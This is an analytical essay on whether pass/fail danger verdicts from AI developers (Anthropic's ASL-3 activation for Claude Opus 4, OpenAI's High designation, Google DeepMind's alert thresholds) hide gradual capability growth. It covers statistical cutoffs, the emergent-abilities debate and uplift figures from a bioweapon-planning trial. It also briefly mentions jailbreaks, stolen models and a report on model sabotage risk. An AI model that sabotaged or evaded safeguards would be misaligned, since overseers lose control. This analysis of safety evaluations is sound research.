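# Do Pass/Fail Danger Verdicts Make Gradual Growth in AI Misuse Capability Look Like Sudden Jumps?

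## How a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, above all with biological or chemical weapons and through cyberattacks. Since 2023, the leading developers have also published policies that tie the test results to precautions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the first. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* post explains that if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company introduces stricter safeguards. The developer writes that level down in advance as a capability threshold. Later it gives a verdict, which is a public yes-or-no statement of whether it treats a given model as having reached the threshold.

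In 2025 two companies each moved a model into a higher danger class while saying they had no proof it belonged there. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had never before applied to a released model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that the model needed these safeguards, but applied them as a precaution because it "could not rule out the need." In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer on a user's behalf, and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry. In the *ChatGPT agent* system card, the model's safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

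### From a threat model to a verdict

A developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, by what route, and at which steps they would fail without help. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, the company had to map likely attackers, their pathways, the bottlenecks a model might remove, and the types of harm. For weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic consulted experts from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity group SecureBio and elsewhere. It concluded that work on such weapons takes a lot of skill and often fails, and that a model would add most of its danger by helping over long periods and many exchanges, rather than by supplying a single fact such as the chemical formula for sarin. No quiz directly measures the sustained help with difficult practical work that Anthropic worries about.

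OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) first limits which capabilities the company tracks. A capability qualifies only if OpenAI can measure it and identify a plausible way for it to cause severe harm, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that older tools could not cause, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

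Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) covers a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) as an example of a basic background. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and so enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, so the two thresholds describe much the same person. Neither company put a figure on "significantly" or "meaningful".

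OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can carry out a biological threat's full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) rewrote the company's thresholds and has one for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. CB-1, for known weapons, keeps most of the CBRN-3 wording and adds that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2, for novel weapons, covers a model that can stand in for the world-leading specialists, a few hundred in all, from whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026. The older version covered help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry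 on a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

Then the developer tests the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a quick check first, then a full assessment if the model was notably more capable than the last model fully assessed. That meant a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in training compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model covered by its framework. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. OpenAI can follow up with "deep dives", which include laboratory studies and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

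Publicly released models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal would hide what the model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore test versions that rarely or never refuse, often called helpful-only models. Anthropic reasoned that attackers might steal a model or jailbreak it (talk it out of its restrictions). OpenAI still treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to prompt models and connect them to tools.

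Company leaders decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and test scores are only part of the evidence. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, including doubts about the tests. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for further investigation. OpenAI's leadership then makes the decision. At Anthropic, under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided based on a written report and informed the board before a release went ahead.

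When Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, it added measures that included separate AI classifiers, which watch the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow band of weapons-related material. Anthropic also reported more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's trained parameters. OpenAI similarly requires protections against misuse, along with tighter security, before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI has committed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

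### Ruling out and ruling in

Anthropic's 2025 policy could require stronger safeguards for a model that nobody had shown to be dangerous. To keep a model under the ordinary safeguards, the company had to show that the model was "sufficiently below" the threshold, with enough margin for later improvements in widely available techniques. If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

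Many of the tests fit that burden because they are rule-out tests. A low score lets the developer say that the model has not reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the knowledge behind its multiple-choice questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause severe harm. A model that fails the questions probably can't help much. A model that passes them might be able to, or it might have memorized the textbook and still be unable to help a novice work out why a cell culture died.

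A high score on a rule-in test would show that the model has reached the threshold, so the test has to measure something closer to the harm itself. One candidate is a trial in which novices with the model complete laboratory work that novices without it cannot. Such trials take time and money, so a model can score too high for the rule-out tests to clear it well before anyone has finished a rule-in test on it. In this middle zone, its scores are too high to rule the danger out but too low, or of the wrong kind, to rule it in. Anthropic expected this and warned, in a footnote to its 2025 policy, of a possibly substantial period in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still could not dismiss the risk.

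| Test results | What the developer can claim | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low on rule-out tests | The model has not reached the threshold | Ordinary |
| High on rule-out tests, nothing conclusive from rule-in tests | The developer cannot rule out that it has | Stronger |
| High on rule-in tests | The model has reached the threshold | Stronger |

A model in the middle zone gets a precautionary designation, which means the developer treats it as over the threshold without finding that it is. "Cannot rule out" therefore triggers the same safeguards as "has crossed", but it is a claim about the developer's evidence rather than about the model. It can become true because the model got better, because the old tests became too easy, or because the company grew less willing to tolerate doubt. A developer could say it whether it puts the probability of danger at 5% or at 60%.

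The timing of a precautionary verdict can also depend on things other than test results. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Opus 4, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready early and to practice running them. Opus 4 also did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Still, the timing of the verdict depended partly on Anthropic's plan to prepare early. Anthropic also said that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

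The outcomes listed in OpenAI's framework do not include the Safety Advisory Group treating a model as High without finding that it is, though OpenAI did not present the list as complete. The group treated ChatGPT agent this way.

Anthropic also reached a verdict outside biology despite considerable doubt, this time a "no" rather than the "yes" it gave Opus 4. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

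### Google DeepMind's alert threshold

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and runs "early warning evaluations" for each. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the scheme to give the company notice before a model reached a CCL. The alert threshold is set below the CCL, with a safety buffer in between, so a model can trigger the alert without having reached the CCL. When that happens, the company examines the model more closely and prepares a response.

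In principle, this gives the public three states to follow, where a plain verdict gives two. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to set off the alert for cyberattacks, in 2025. It stayed below the CCL for CBRN, although the company's assessment, as quoted by the AI Agent Index, described a general trend of rising capability across three generations of Gemini. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons at greater length, set off the CBRN alert. Google DeepMind wrote that it needed more evaluation to determine whether the model had reached the CCL, and added mitigations in the meantime. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* blurred the distinction between the alert and the CCL by saying that the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas" before explaining that the threshold was an early warning.

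By November the company had completed its analysis and concluded that Deep Think was below the CCL after all, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers the next major model. Gemini 3 Pro did not even set off the CBRN alert. Yet it scored significantly higher than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, though its score did not change significantly on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's questions on practical laboratory problems.

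This is partly because Google DeepMind revised the definition in September. The earlier CCL described a model giving a low-resourced actor significant help with scientific protocols, leading to a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties. The later one describes uplift, meaning an improvement over what people could do without the model, that results in additional expected harm at a severe scale. Google DeepMind considers the revised definition better calibrated to real-world harm, and it may well be right. It also had other evidence, including expert red-teaming that found minimal uplift and preliminary results from a laboratory trial with an earlier Gemini. But someone who followed only the labels would have seen biological danger rise in August and fall in November, while scores on these two benchmarks held steady or rose.

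The cyber alert has the opposite problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all triggered it without reaching the CCL, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to ConductAtlas. Once every new model triggers the alert, it can't show how much the models differ in cyber capability.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lets the company respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold, provided that it judges the risks acceptable and the model still far from the critical capability level (CCL). The company can also adjust the threshold when fast progress has made the buffer too small. The April 2026 version introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are set below the CCLs. In the CBRN domain, they cover attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. These levels add intermediate thresholds, but a model's progress still registers only when it reaches one.

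### Two possible distortions

One way verdicts like these could mislead is by making gradual growth look like a sudden jump. Anthropic deployed all its models under ASL-2 until May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. An observer who saw only the labels might conclude that Claude had suddenly become dangerous. But the labels don't show whether the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 was unusually large, as the outside testers' remarks suggest, or about the same size as earlier gains but enough to take the model past the point where the company could still rule the danger out.

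Pass/fail verdicts can also hide growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already showed some improvement on proxy tasks for biological weapons, but its safety level stayed the same. The same can happen above the threshold, where a later Claude model could be far more capable than Opus 4 and still be labeled ASL-3.

A jump in the verdict is misleading if the underlying scores rose at roughly their usual pace around that time, and a period with no change in the verdict is misleading if the scores kept rising during it.

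## What a cutoff does to a smoothly rising score

The simplest verdict compares a model's test score, s, with a cutoff, T. If s is at least T, the verdict V is 1, and the developer treats the model as over the threshold. Otherwise V is 0. Real verdicts rest on several tests and a good deal of judgment, but this formula shows how a verdict can jump while the score rises smoothly.

Someone who sees only V can't tell how far the score is from T, how fast it is rising or how uncertain it is. With T at 60, models that score 60 and 95 both get a 1, while models that score 5 and 59 both get a 0. A record of five 0s followed by three 1s could equally come from a score that climbs four points with every release or from one that stays at 45 for five releases and then jumps to 90.

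### One rising line, several dates

A hypothetical developer releases eight models. They score 40, 44, 48 and so on up to 68 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the developer has set T at 60. Each score has a standard error of 4, so repeating the test with new questions of the same kind would typically change the score by about four points.

Under a plain cutoff, the verdict flips at the sixth release, which scores 60. That model gained four points on its predecessor, as did every other model after the first. The verdict changes at only one of these seven equal gains. It stays the same during the 16-point climb from 40 to 56 and during the eight-point rise after the flip.

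The verdict flips on a different date if the developer takes the uncertainty into account. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 7.84 points, on either side of a score. A cautious developer might use the test as a rule-out test and clear a model only if the whole interval lies below 60. The model that scores 52 just passes, because its interval ends at 59.84, but the model that scores 56 fails, so the verdict flips at the fifth release. A developer who demands proof of danger would use the same test as a rule-in test and judge a model dangerous only if the whole interval lies at or above 60, which first happens at the eighth release.

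| Release | Score | 95% interval | Plain cutoff | Rule-out test | Rule-in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 32.2 to 47.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 44 | 36.2 to 51.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 48 | 40.2 to 55.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 52 | 44.2 to 59.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 56 | 48.2 to 63.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 52.2 to 67.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 64 | 56.2 to 71.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 68 | 60.2 to 75.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

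If the releases come six months apart, the same straight line produces "jumps" as much as 18 months apart. Even rounding 1.96 up to 2, as many people do, would flip the rule-out verdict at the fourth release instead of the fifth.

The fifth, sixth and seventh releases are in the middle zone, whose width depends on the test as much as on the models. If the developer used four times as many questions, the standard error would halve to 2. The rule-out verdict would then change at the sixth release and the rule-in verdict at the seventh. So a precautionary designation can come later because the developer used a longer test.

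The table also assumes that every measured score falls exactly on the line, but real scores vary around it. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a model whose true score is 56 has a 16% chance of a measured score of 60 or more, and a model whose true score is 60 has an even chance of a measured score below 60. Under the plain cutoff, the first flip then comes at the sixth release only about 41% of the time, earlier about 18% of the time, and at the seventh release about 35% of the time.

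Infrequent releases make the flip look bigger. Suppose the developer releases only every third model, so the public gets models scoring 40, 52 and 64. The plain cutoff and the rule-out test now both flip at 64, and the label changes just as the public score rises 12 points. Part of this jump is real, because users went from a 52 to a 64 in one day, even though the developer's own models improved gradually, through 56 and 60.

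Running several tests can make the verdict flip earlier. If a developer runs five tests that follow the same line with independent errors, and a score of 60 or more on any of them triggers the verdict, the chance of a flip at a true score of 56 is 58%, compared with 16% for one test. Real tests of biology knowledge overlap, so they would share some errors and the effect would be smaller. Under this rule, though, an extra test can only make a "yes" more likely, so the developer could flip the verdict between two equally capable models by adding a test. If the rule required high scores on every test, an extra test could only delay a "yes".

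### What statisticians found when they split scales in two

Doctors routinely cut a continuous measurement in two when they call a patient "hypertensive" or "obese". Statisticians have warned medical researchers against analyzing data this way. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006) report in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* that researchers who split a normally distributed measurement at its median keep only 65% of the statistical efficiency, which is about as bad as discarding a third of the data. With an exponentially distributed measurement, they keep 48%.

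These percentages don't apply to AI verdicts, which cover a handful of models rather than hundreds of patients. The paper's other objections apply better. A cutoff makes patients just above and just below it look very different when they are nearly alike, and it hides large differences between patients on the same side. With only two groups, researchers also can't detect a curve in the relationship between the measurement and the outcome.

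Royston and his coauthors also describe what happens when studies use different cutoffs. Ten breast cancer studies each split patients at its own median for a measure of cell division, and the medians ranged from 2.6% to 12.5%. The same measurement could count as "high" in one study and "low" in another. AI developers also set their own cutoffs, so a "yes" from one company and a "no" from another don't show which model is more capable.

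A worse practice is to try many cutoffs and keep the one that gives the most striking result. According to Royston and his coauthors, this raises the false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to between 25% and 50%. Developers who write their thresholds down in advance avoid this problem if they don't change them after seeing the scores.

Dividing a measurement into more than two groups loses less information. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, say the loss can be quite small with four or five groups, but they prefer to keep the measurement continuous. In a model of survival with a liver disease, the blood level of bilirubin explained 31% more of the variation as a continuous measurement than when they split it at the median.

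None of them objects to using two classes when someone has to act. A doctor has to either treat a patient or not, and Royston and his coauthors call two classes "necessary and sensible in clinical settings". They object to researchers using the classes as data. A developer has to decide about safeguards just as a doctor has to decide about treatment, but an observer who infers the growth of AI capability from a list of such decisions is making the same mistake as those researchers.

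Gelman and Stern's *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) describes a related mistake, which is to conclude that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not. Statistical significance is the cutoff that researchers use to decide whether a result stands out from chance. Suppose that one study estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another estimates 10 with the same standard error. Only the first estimate is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of about 14, which chance could easily produce.

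A cutoff can exaggerate the difference between two results even when their p-values are much further apart than 0.049 and 0.051. Gelman (2019), in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, compared a p-value of 0.2, which nearly everyone ignores, with one of 0.005, which most researchers treat as very strong evidence. The underlying estimates are only 1.53 standard errors apart. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be about 1.1 times its own standard error.

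The invented developer's sixth release likewise beats the fifth by four points, but the standard error of that difference is about 5.7. Even its eight-point lead over the fourth release isn't statistically significant by conventional standards. So the scores that change the verdict to "yes" don't establish that the sixth release is better than either of its two predecessors. If all the models answered the same questions, some of the error would cancel out and the comparison would be more precise, but an observer would need the scores to make it.

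### Were the sudden abilities of language models a mirage?

AI researchers have also argued about cutoffs, beginning with jumps in ability between smaller and larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arithmetic was a common example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a case in which a model with 6 billion parameters (trained values) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The largest model was more than 13 times the size of the next largest, so nobody saw how accuracy changed between those two sizes.

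In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo suggested instead, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the models improved smoothly and that the researchers' scoring produced the jumps. Their argument starts from the finding that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows. For a model with N parameters, the probability p of getting a single token (here, one digit) right is roughly exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is a constant and α is negative. As N grows, p rises smoothly toward 1.

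If a model gets credit for an L-digit answer only when every digit is right, and the digits are independent, its accuracy is about p^L, where p is the chance of getting each digit right. The expected number of wrong digits is about L(1−p). For a five-digit answer, as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the expected number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, while accuracy rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Schaeffer and his coauthors acknowledged that real digits aren't independent, but thought the approximation matched the published jumps well.

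"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" re-scored the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3 models to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Under all-or-nothing accuracy, scores on four- and five-digit answers appeared to jump as the models got larger. The same answers improved smoothly when scored by the number of edits needed to correct them. The researchers then generated more test questions and found that even the small models did better than chance. Earlier tests had too few questions to detect such low success rates.

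For models they couldn't query, they used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had marked by hand appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple-choice grading, neither of which gives partial credit. Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps on some tasks under multiple-choice grading, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which uses the probability a model gives to each answer.

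The last experiment by Schaeffer and his coauthors is the closest to a safety verdict. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they invented a score that counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff. With some cutoffs, the networks seemed to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct images.

A pass/fail verdict is even coarser than these scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes between putting a cutoff on each of many questions and putting one cutoff on an overall score. In the first case, the benchmark reports the share of questions a model passes, which can rise steeply but still takes intermediate values. In the second, the result goes directly from 0 to 1, however smoothly the score rises.

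The paper won an award at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and commentators quickly drew larger conclusions from it. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI covered it under a heading that said artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable". The AI researcher Andrew Ng took it as support for the view that harmful uses of AI will grow gradually too. In a letter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he predicted that people would have plenty of time to spot problems, as long as they keep testing and monitoring their systems. Schaeffer and his coauthors had more cautiously written that some claimed emergent abilities appeared to be mirages, and that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have real ones.

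Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that all-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice. A user who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. He agreed that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the jump in advance, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. On some tasks, including transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, the smoother measures jumped as well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds the suspicion that researchers may find the smooth measure only in hindsight, once they have seen the jump and know where to look.

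The smooth measure has its own problems. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and his coauthors plotted some results on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest.

Other researchers looked for jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the models did no better than random guessing until their average prediction error fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The same turning point appeared when the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer. Du and colleagues describe performance after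 that point as rising gradually rather than suddenly.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, think that both sides have missed the role of luck. They partly reset a small language model 80 times with different random starting values and trained every copy on the same mix of news text and exam questions. With one such mix, the copies split into two clusters, one that could hardly produce a valid multiple-choice answer and one that reliably could. A larger model trained on the same mix landed in the better cluster every time. The split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure.

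On this account, each model either has the skill or lacks it, while the probability of having it rises smoothly with size. Training a frontier model costs too much to repeat 80 times, so the public sees the result of only one training run per generation. Two successive models can therefore differ sharply even though the probability barely changed. Zhao's experiments used small models and simple skills, and nobody knows whether the abilities behind a CBRN threshold behave this way.

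Some evidence also supports gradual growth. Sun and Wang, whose work Berti and colleagues summarize, examined thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. That seems right, and it leaves Ng's prediction with little support, because the mirage paper showed that a scoring rule can create an apparent jump but couldn't show that any particular dangerous ability will arrive slowly.

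### When a smooth improvement produces a real step

Ng illustrated his argument with a combination lock that needs ten correct digits. If a model's odds on each digit improve gradually, its odds of getting all ten will seem to jump, but someone who counts correct digits will see steady progress. That count doesn't matter to a person who wants to open the lock, though, because nine correct digits leave it shut.

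Many harmful projects resemble the lock, because they consist of steps that must all succeed. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, each with probability r of success. The whole attack then succeeds with probability r^10. As r rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.95, overall success rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. Improving the reliability of each step by less than a fifth therefore makes the attack more than five times as likely to work.

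Schaeffer and his coauthors used this same formula to explain the jumps away. In their case, all-or-nothing scoring exaggerated a steady improvement in accuracy on individual digits. Here the all-or-nothing result is the harm itself, so a smoother measure would understate the change.

The effect is even stronger on the length at which a project becomes more likely to fail than to succeed. That length is ln(0.5)/ln(r), where r is the success rate per step, which gives about three steps at 0.80 and about 69 at 0.99. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy on short tasks, which may look disappointing on a benchmark, can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

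| Reliability per step | Ten steps, one attempt each | Ten steps, one retry each | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 66% | 3.1 |
| 0.85 | 20% | 80% | 4.3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 90% | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 98% | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | More than 99% | 69 |

In the retry column, the attacker can tell when a step has failed and try it once more. Overall success is then already 66% at a per-step success rate of 0.80, and the later gains are much smaller. The steep rise therefore depends on failed steps being hard to notice or redo. That is true of some laboratory work, but a novice with enough time and materials can repeat many laboratory steps.

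Real models don't follow the formula closely either. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) tests models on tasks in simulated phone apps. GPT-5 completed 44% of tasks that needed up to five steps, 31% of those that needed six to ten, and 14% of longer ones. If tasks in the middle group have about twice as many steps as those in the shortest, and each step succeeds or fails independently, GPT-5 would be expected to complete about 19% of the middle group. It did better, perhaps because it can recover from some mistakes.

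Other models do worse than the formula predicts, because a long task requires more than a series of short ones. *h1* (2025) tested a model trained only on single grade-school math problems. It solved 87% of those problems, 37% of the chained problems at the next length up, and none at the longest length. *h1* concludes that better accuracy per step may not compound unless developers also train the model on long tasks. An attacker who makes the plan and uses a model only for advice on each step might avoid this weakness, but a model working alone would not.

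Competition can also produce a step, without any chain. Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, collected examples in which a technology improved steadily for a long time and then overtook its rival within a few years. Steam engines appeared around 1700 and had no visible effect on horses for the first 120 years. Between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. His other example is chess, in a passage that ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026) reproduces. Computers gained 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. In 2000 a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90%.

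The chess figures are slightly inconsistent. On the Elo scale, a player with a lead of about 380 points can expect to win 90% of the available points, counting a draw as half. To go from losing 90% to winning 90%, the computers had to gain about 760 points, which would take 15 years at 50 points a year. Ten years at that rate would reduce the grandmaster's share of the points from about 81% to 19%. Progress may have been faster than average in that decade. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found regular progress except for one notable jump in 2008, worth about four years of ordinary progress.

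Jones's point still holds after the correction, since 15 years is short compared with the history of computer chess. But it depends on choosing a grandmaster as the opponent. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* notes that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating world champion Garry Kasparov. They went from losing to winning fairly quickly against any one player, even though their progress across the whole range was slow.

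Would-be attackers also differ in skill. A trained biologist who lacks one technique needs less help than someone with no laboratory experience, so a steadily improving model would put a weapon within their reach at different times. Each might go from almost certain failure to likely success within one or two model generations, while the number of capable people grew gradually. The horse example mixes these effects, because the number of horses also depended on prices and on how quickly thousands of owners changed their minds.

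So harm can rise sharply even when capability rises smoothly, but the sharp rise needn't come when the verdict flips. In the ten-step attack without retries, a cutoff at a per-step reliability of 0.80 flips the verdict when the attack would work 11% of the time. The rise to 60% comes afterward, while the label stays the same. With the cutoff at 0.95, most of that rise has already happened when the label changes. A verdict would flip just as abruptly if the developer were measuring knowledge that does almost nothing for an attacker's chances.

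All three would publish the same record, a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s. An observer can't tell from the flipped verdict alone whether the cutoff created the jump or the danger really rose. To find out, they would need the scores on both sides of the flip, evidence of how those scores translate into completed attacks, and a reason to think that equal gaps in score mean equal gaps in capability.

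## The scores behind Anthropic's ASL-3 activation and later verdicts

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. On the same day, it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models gives their results on the same biological tests, often next to those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive, but it published enough for outsiders to examine whether Opus 4 stood apart from earlier models.

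### The acquisition trial

The test closest to the actual harm was a trial in which people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 participants, who came from the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. One group had only basic internet resources. The others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed, including its extended thinking mode and research tools. Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covers the key steps.

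The internet-only group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing the score with the model by the score without it, and the uplift was 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Anthropic had published two thresholds for judging such results in February. An uplift of up to 2.8× would keep the risk acceptable, and one of 5× or more would create significant additional risk.

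Opus 4 scored below the written threshold, but the verdict still changed because Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out ASL-3. Its policy permits this because a model has to be below the threshold by some margin, but Anthropic never said how large a margin this test required. Three months earlier, it had reported an uplift of about 2.1× for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and left that model under ASL-2. If this test had a working cutoff, it was unpublished and lay somewhere between the two models' results.

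Deloitte's grading also counted critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to make a plan fail. Every participant made at least one, with or without Claude. The Opus 4 group got many more steps right than the internet-only group, but if every step has to work, nobody in either group had a working plan.

### A ratio that can't reach its own upper line

If 100% is the highest possible score, a group that starts from 25% can't improve by more than 4×, and the Opus 4 group would have had to average 125% to reach 5×. Ho and Berg (2025) raised this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, and noted that Anthropic hadn't given the range of possible scores.

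According to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic derived the lines for an imagined "real-world" trial, in which people would also have to get materials and equipment and keep going after setbacks. Unaided people would presumably succeed so rarely in such a trial that a model could multiply their chances by five, for example from 2% to 10%. Anthropic then applied similar lines to written plans and described this as conservative. The Opus 4 group would have reached the 2.8× line with an average of 70%, but no group could reach the 5× line, because perfect plans from every participant would give only 4×.

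Anthropic offered an alternative to the 5× threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term. If it means the difference between the two groups' scores, the group with the model would need to score 105%, which is also impossible. Ho and Berg suggest that Anthropic may have divided that difference by the score of the group with the model. That formula equals 1 − 1/uplift, so 0.8 is equivalent to 5×, and Opus 4 would score 0.60. The number may instead be left over from February, when Anthropic had pre-registered an average score of 80% in the group with the model as a sign of ASL-3 capability. Here, an average of 80% would be an uplift of 3.2×. Opus 4 falls short under all three readings, but a model could pass only if 0.8 refers to the average score.

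### How uncertain the 2.53× is

Anthropic gave the scores as 25% ± 13%, 42% ± 11% and 63% ± 13%, but didn't explain the "±" where it reported the trial. It could be the standard deviation, which measures how widely participants' scores spread around the average, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the average. It is unlikely to be the standard error. With nine people in a group, a standard error of 13 points would mean a standard deviation of about 39. In a group that averages 25%, most people would have to score close to either 0 or 100 to produce that much spread.

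The ratio's uncertainty comes from both averages. If m is the score with the model and c is the control score, the relative standard error of m/c is roughly √[(SE_m/m)² + (SE_c/c)²]. If each group had nine people and "± 13" is a standard deviation, each average has a standard error of about 4.3 points, which is 7% of Opus 4's score and 17% of the control score. The ratio's relative standard error is then about 19%. The intervals below use this formula on a logarithmic scale.

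| If "±" means | Opus 4's uplift (95% interval) | Sonnet 4's uplift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of participants' scores | 1.8× to 3.6× | 1.2× to 2.5× |
| Half-width of a 95% confidence interval | 1.4× to 4.4× | 0.9× to 3.0× |

The 4.4× is above the ceiling of 4×, which suggests that the approximation is rough. Still, both intervals for Opus 4 include 2.8×, so the trial can't establish whether the model is above or below that value. Sonnet 4's interval stays below 2.8× only if "±" is the standard deviation.

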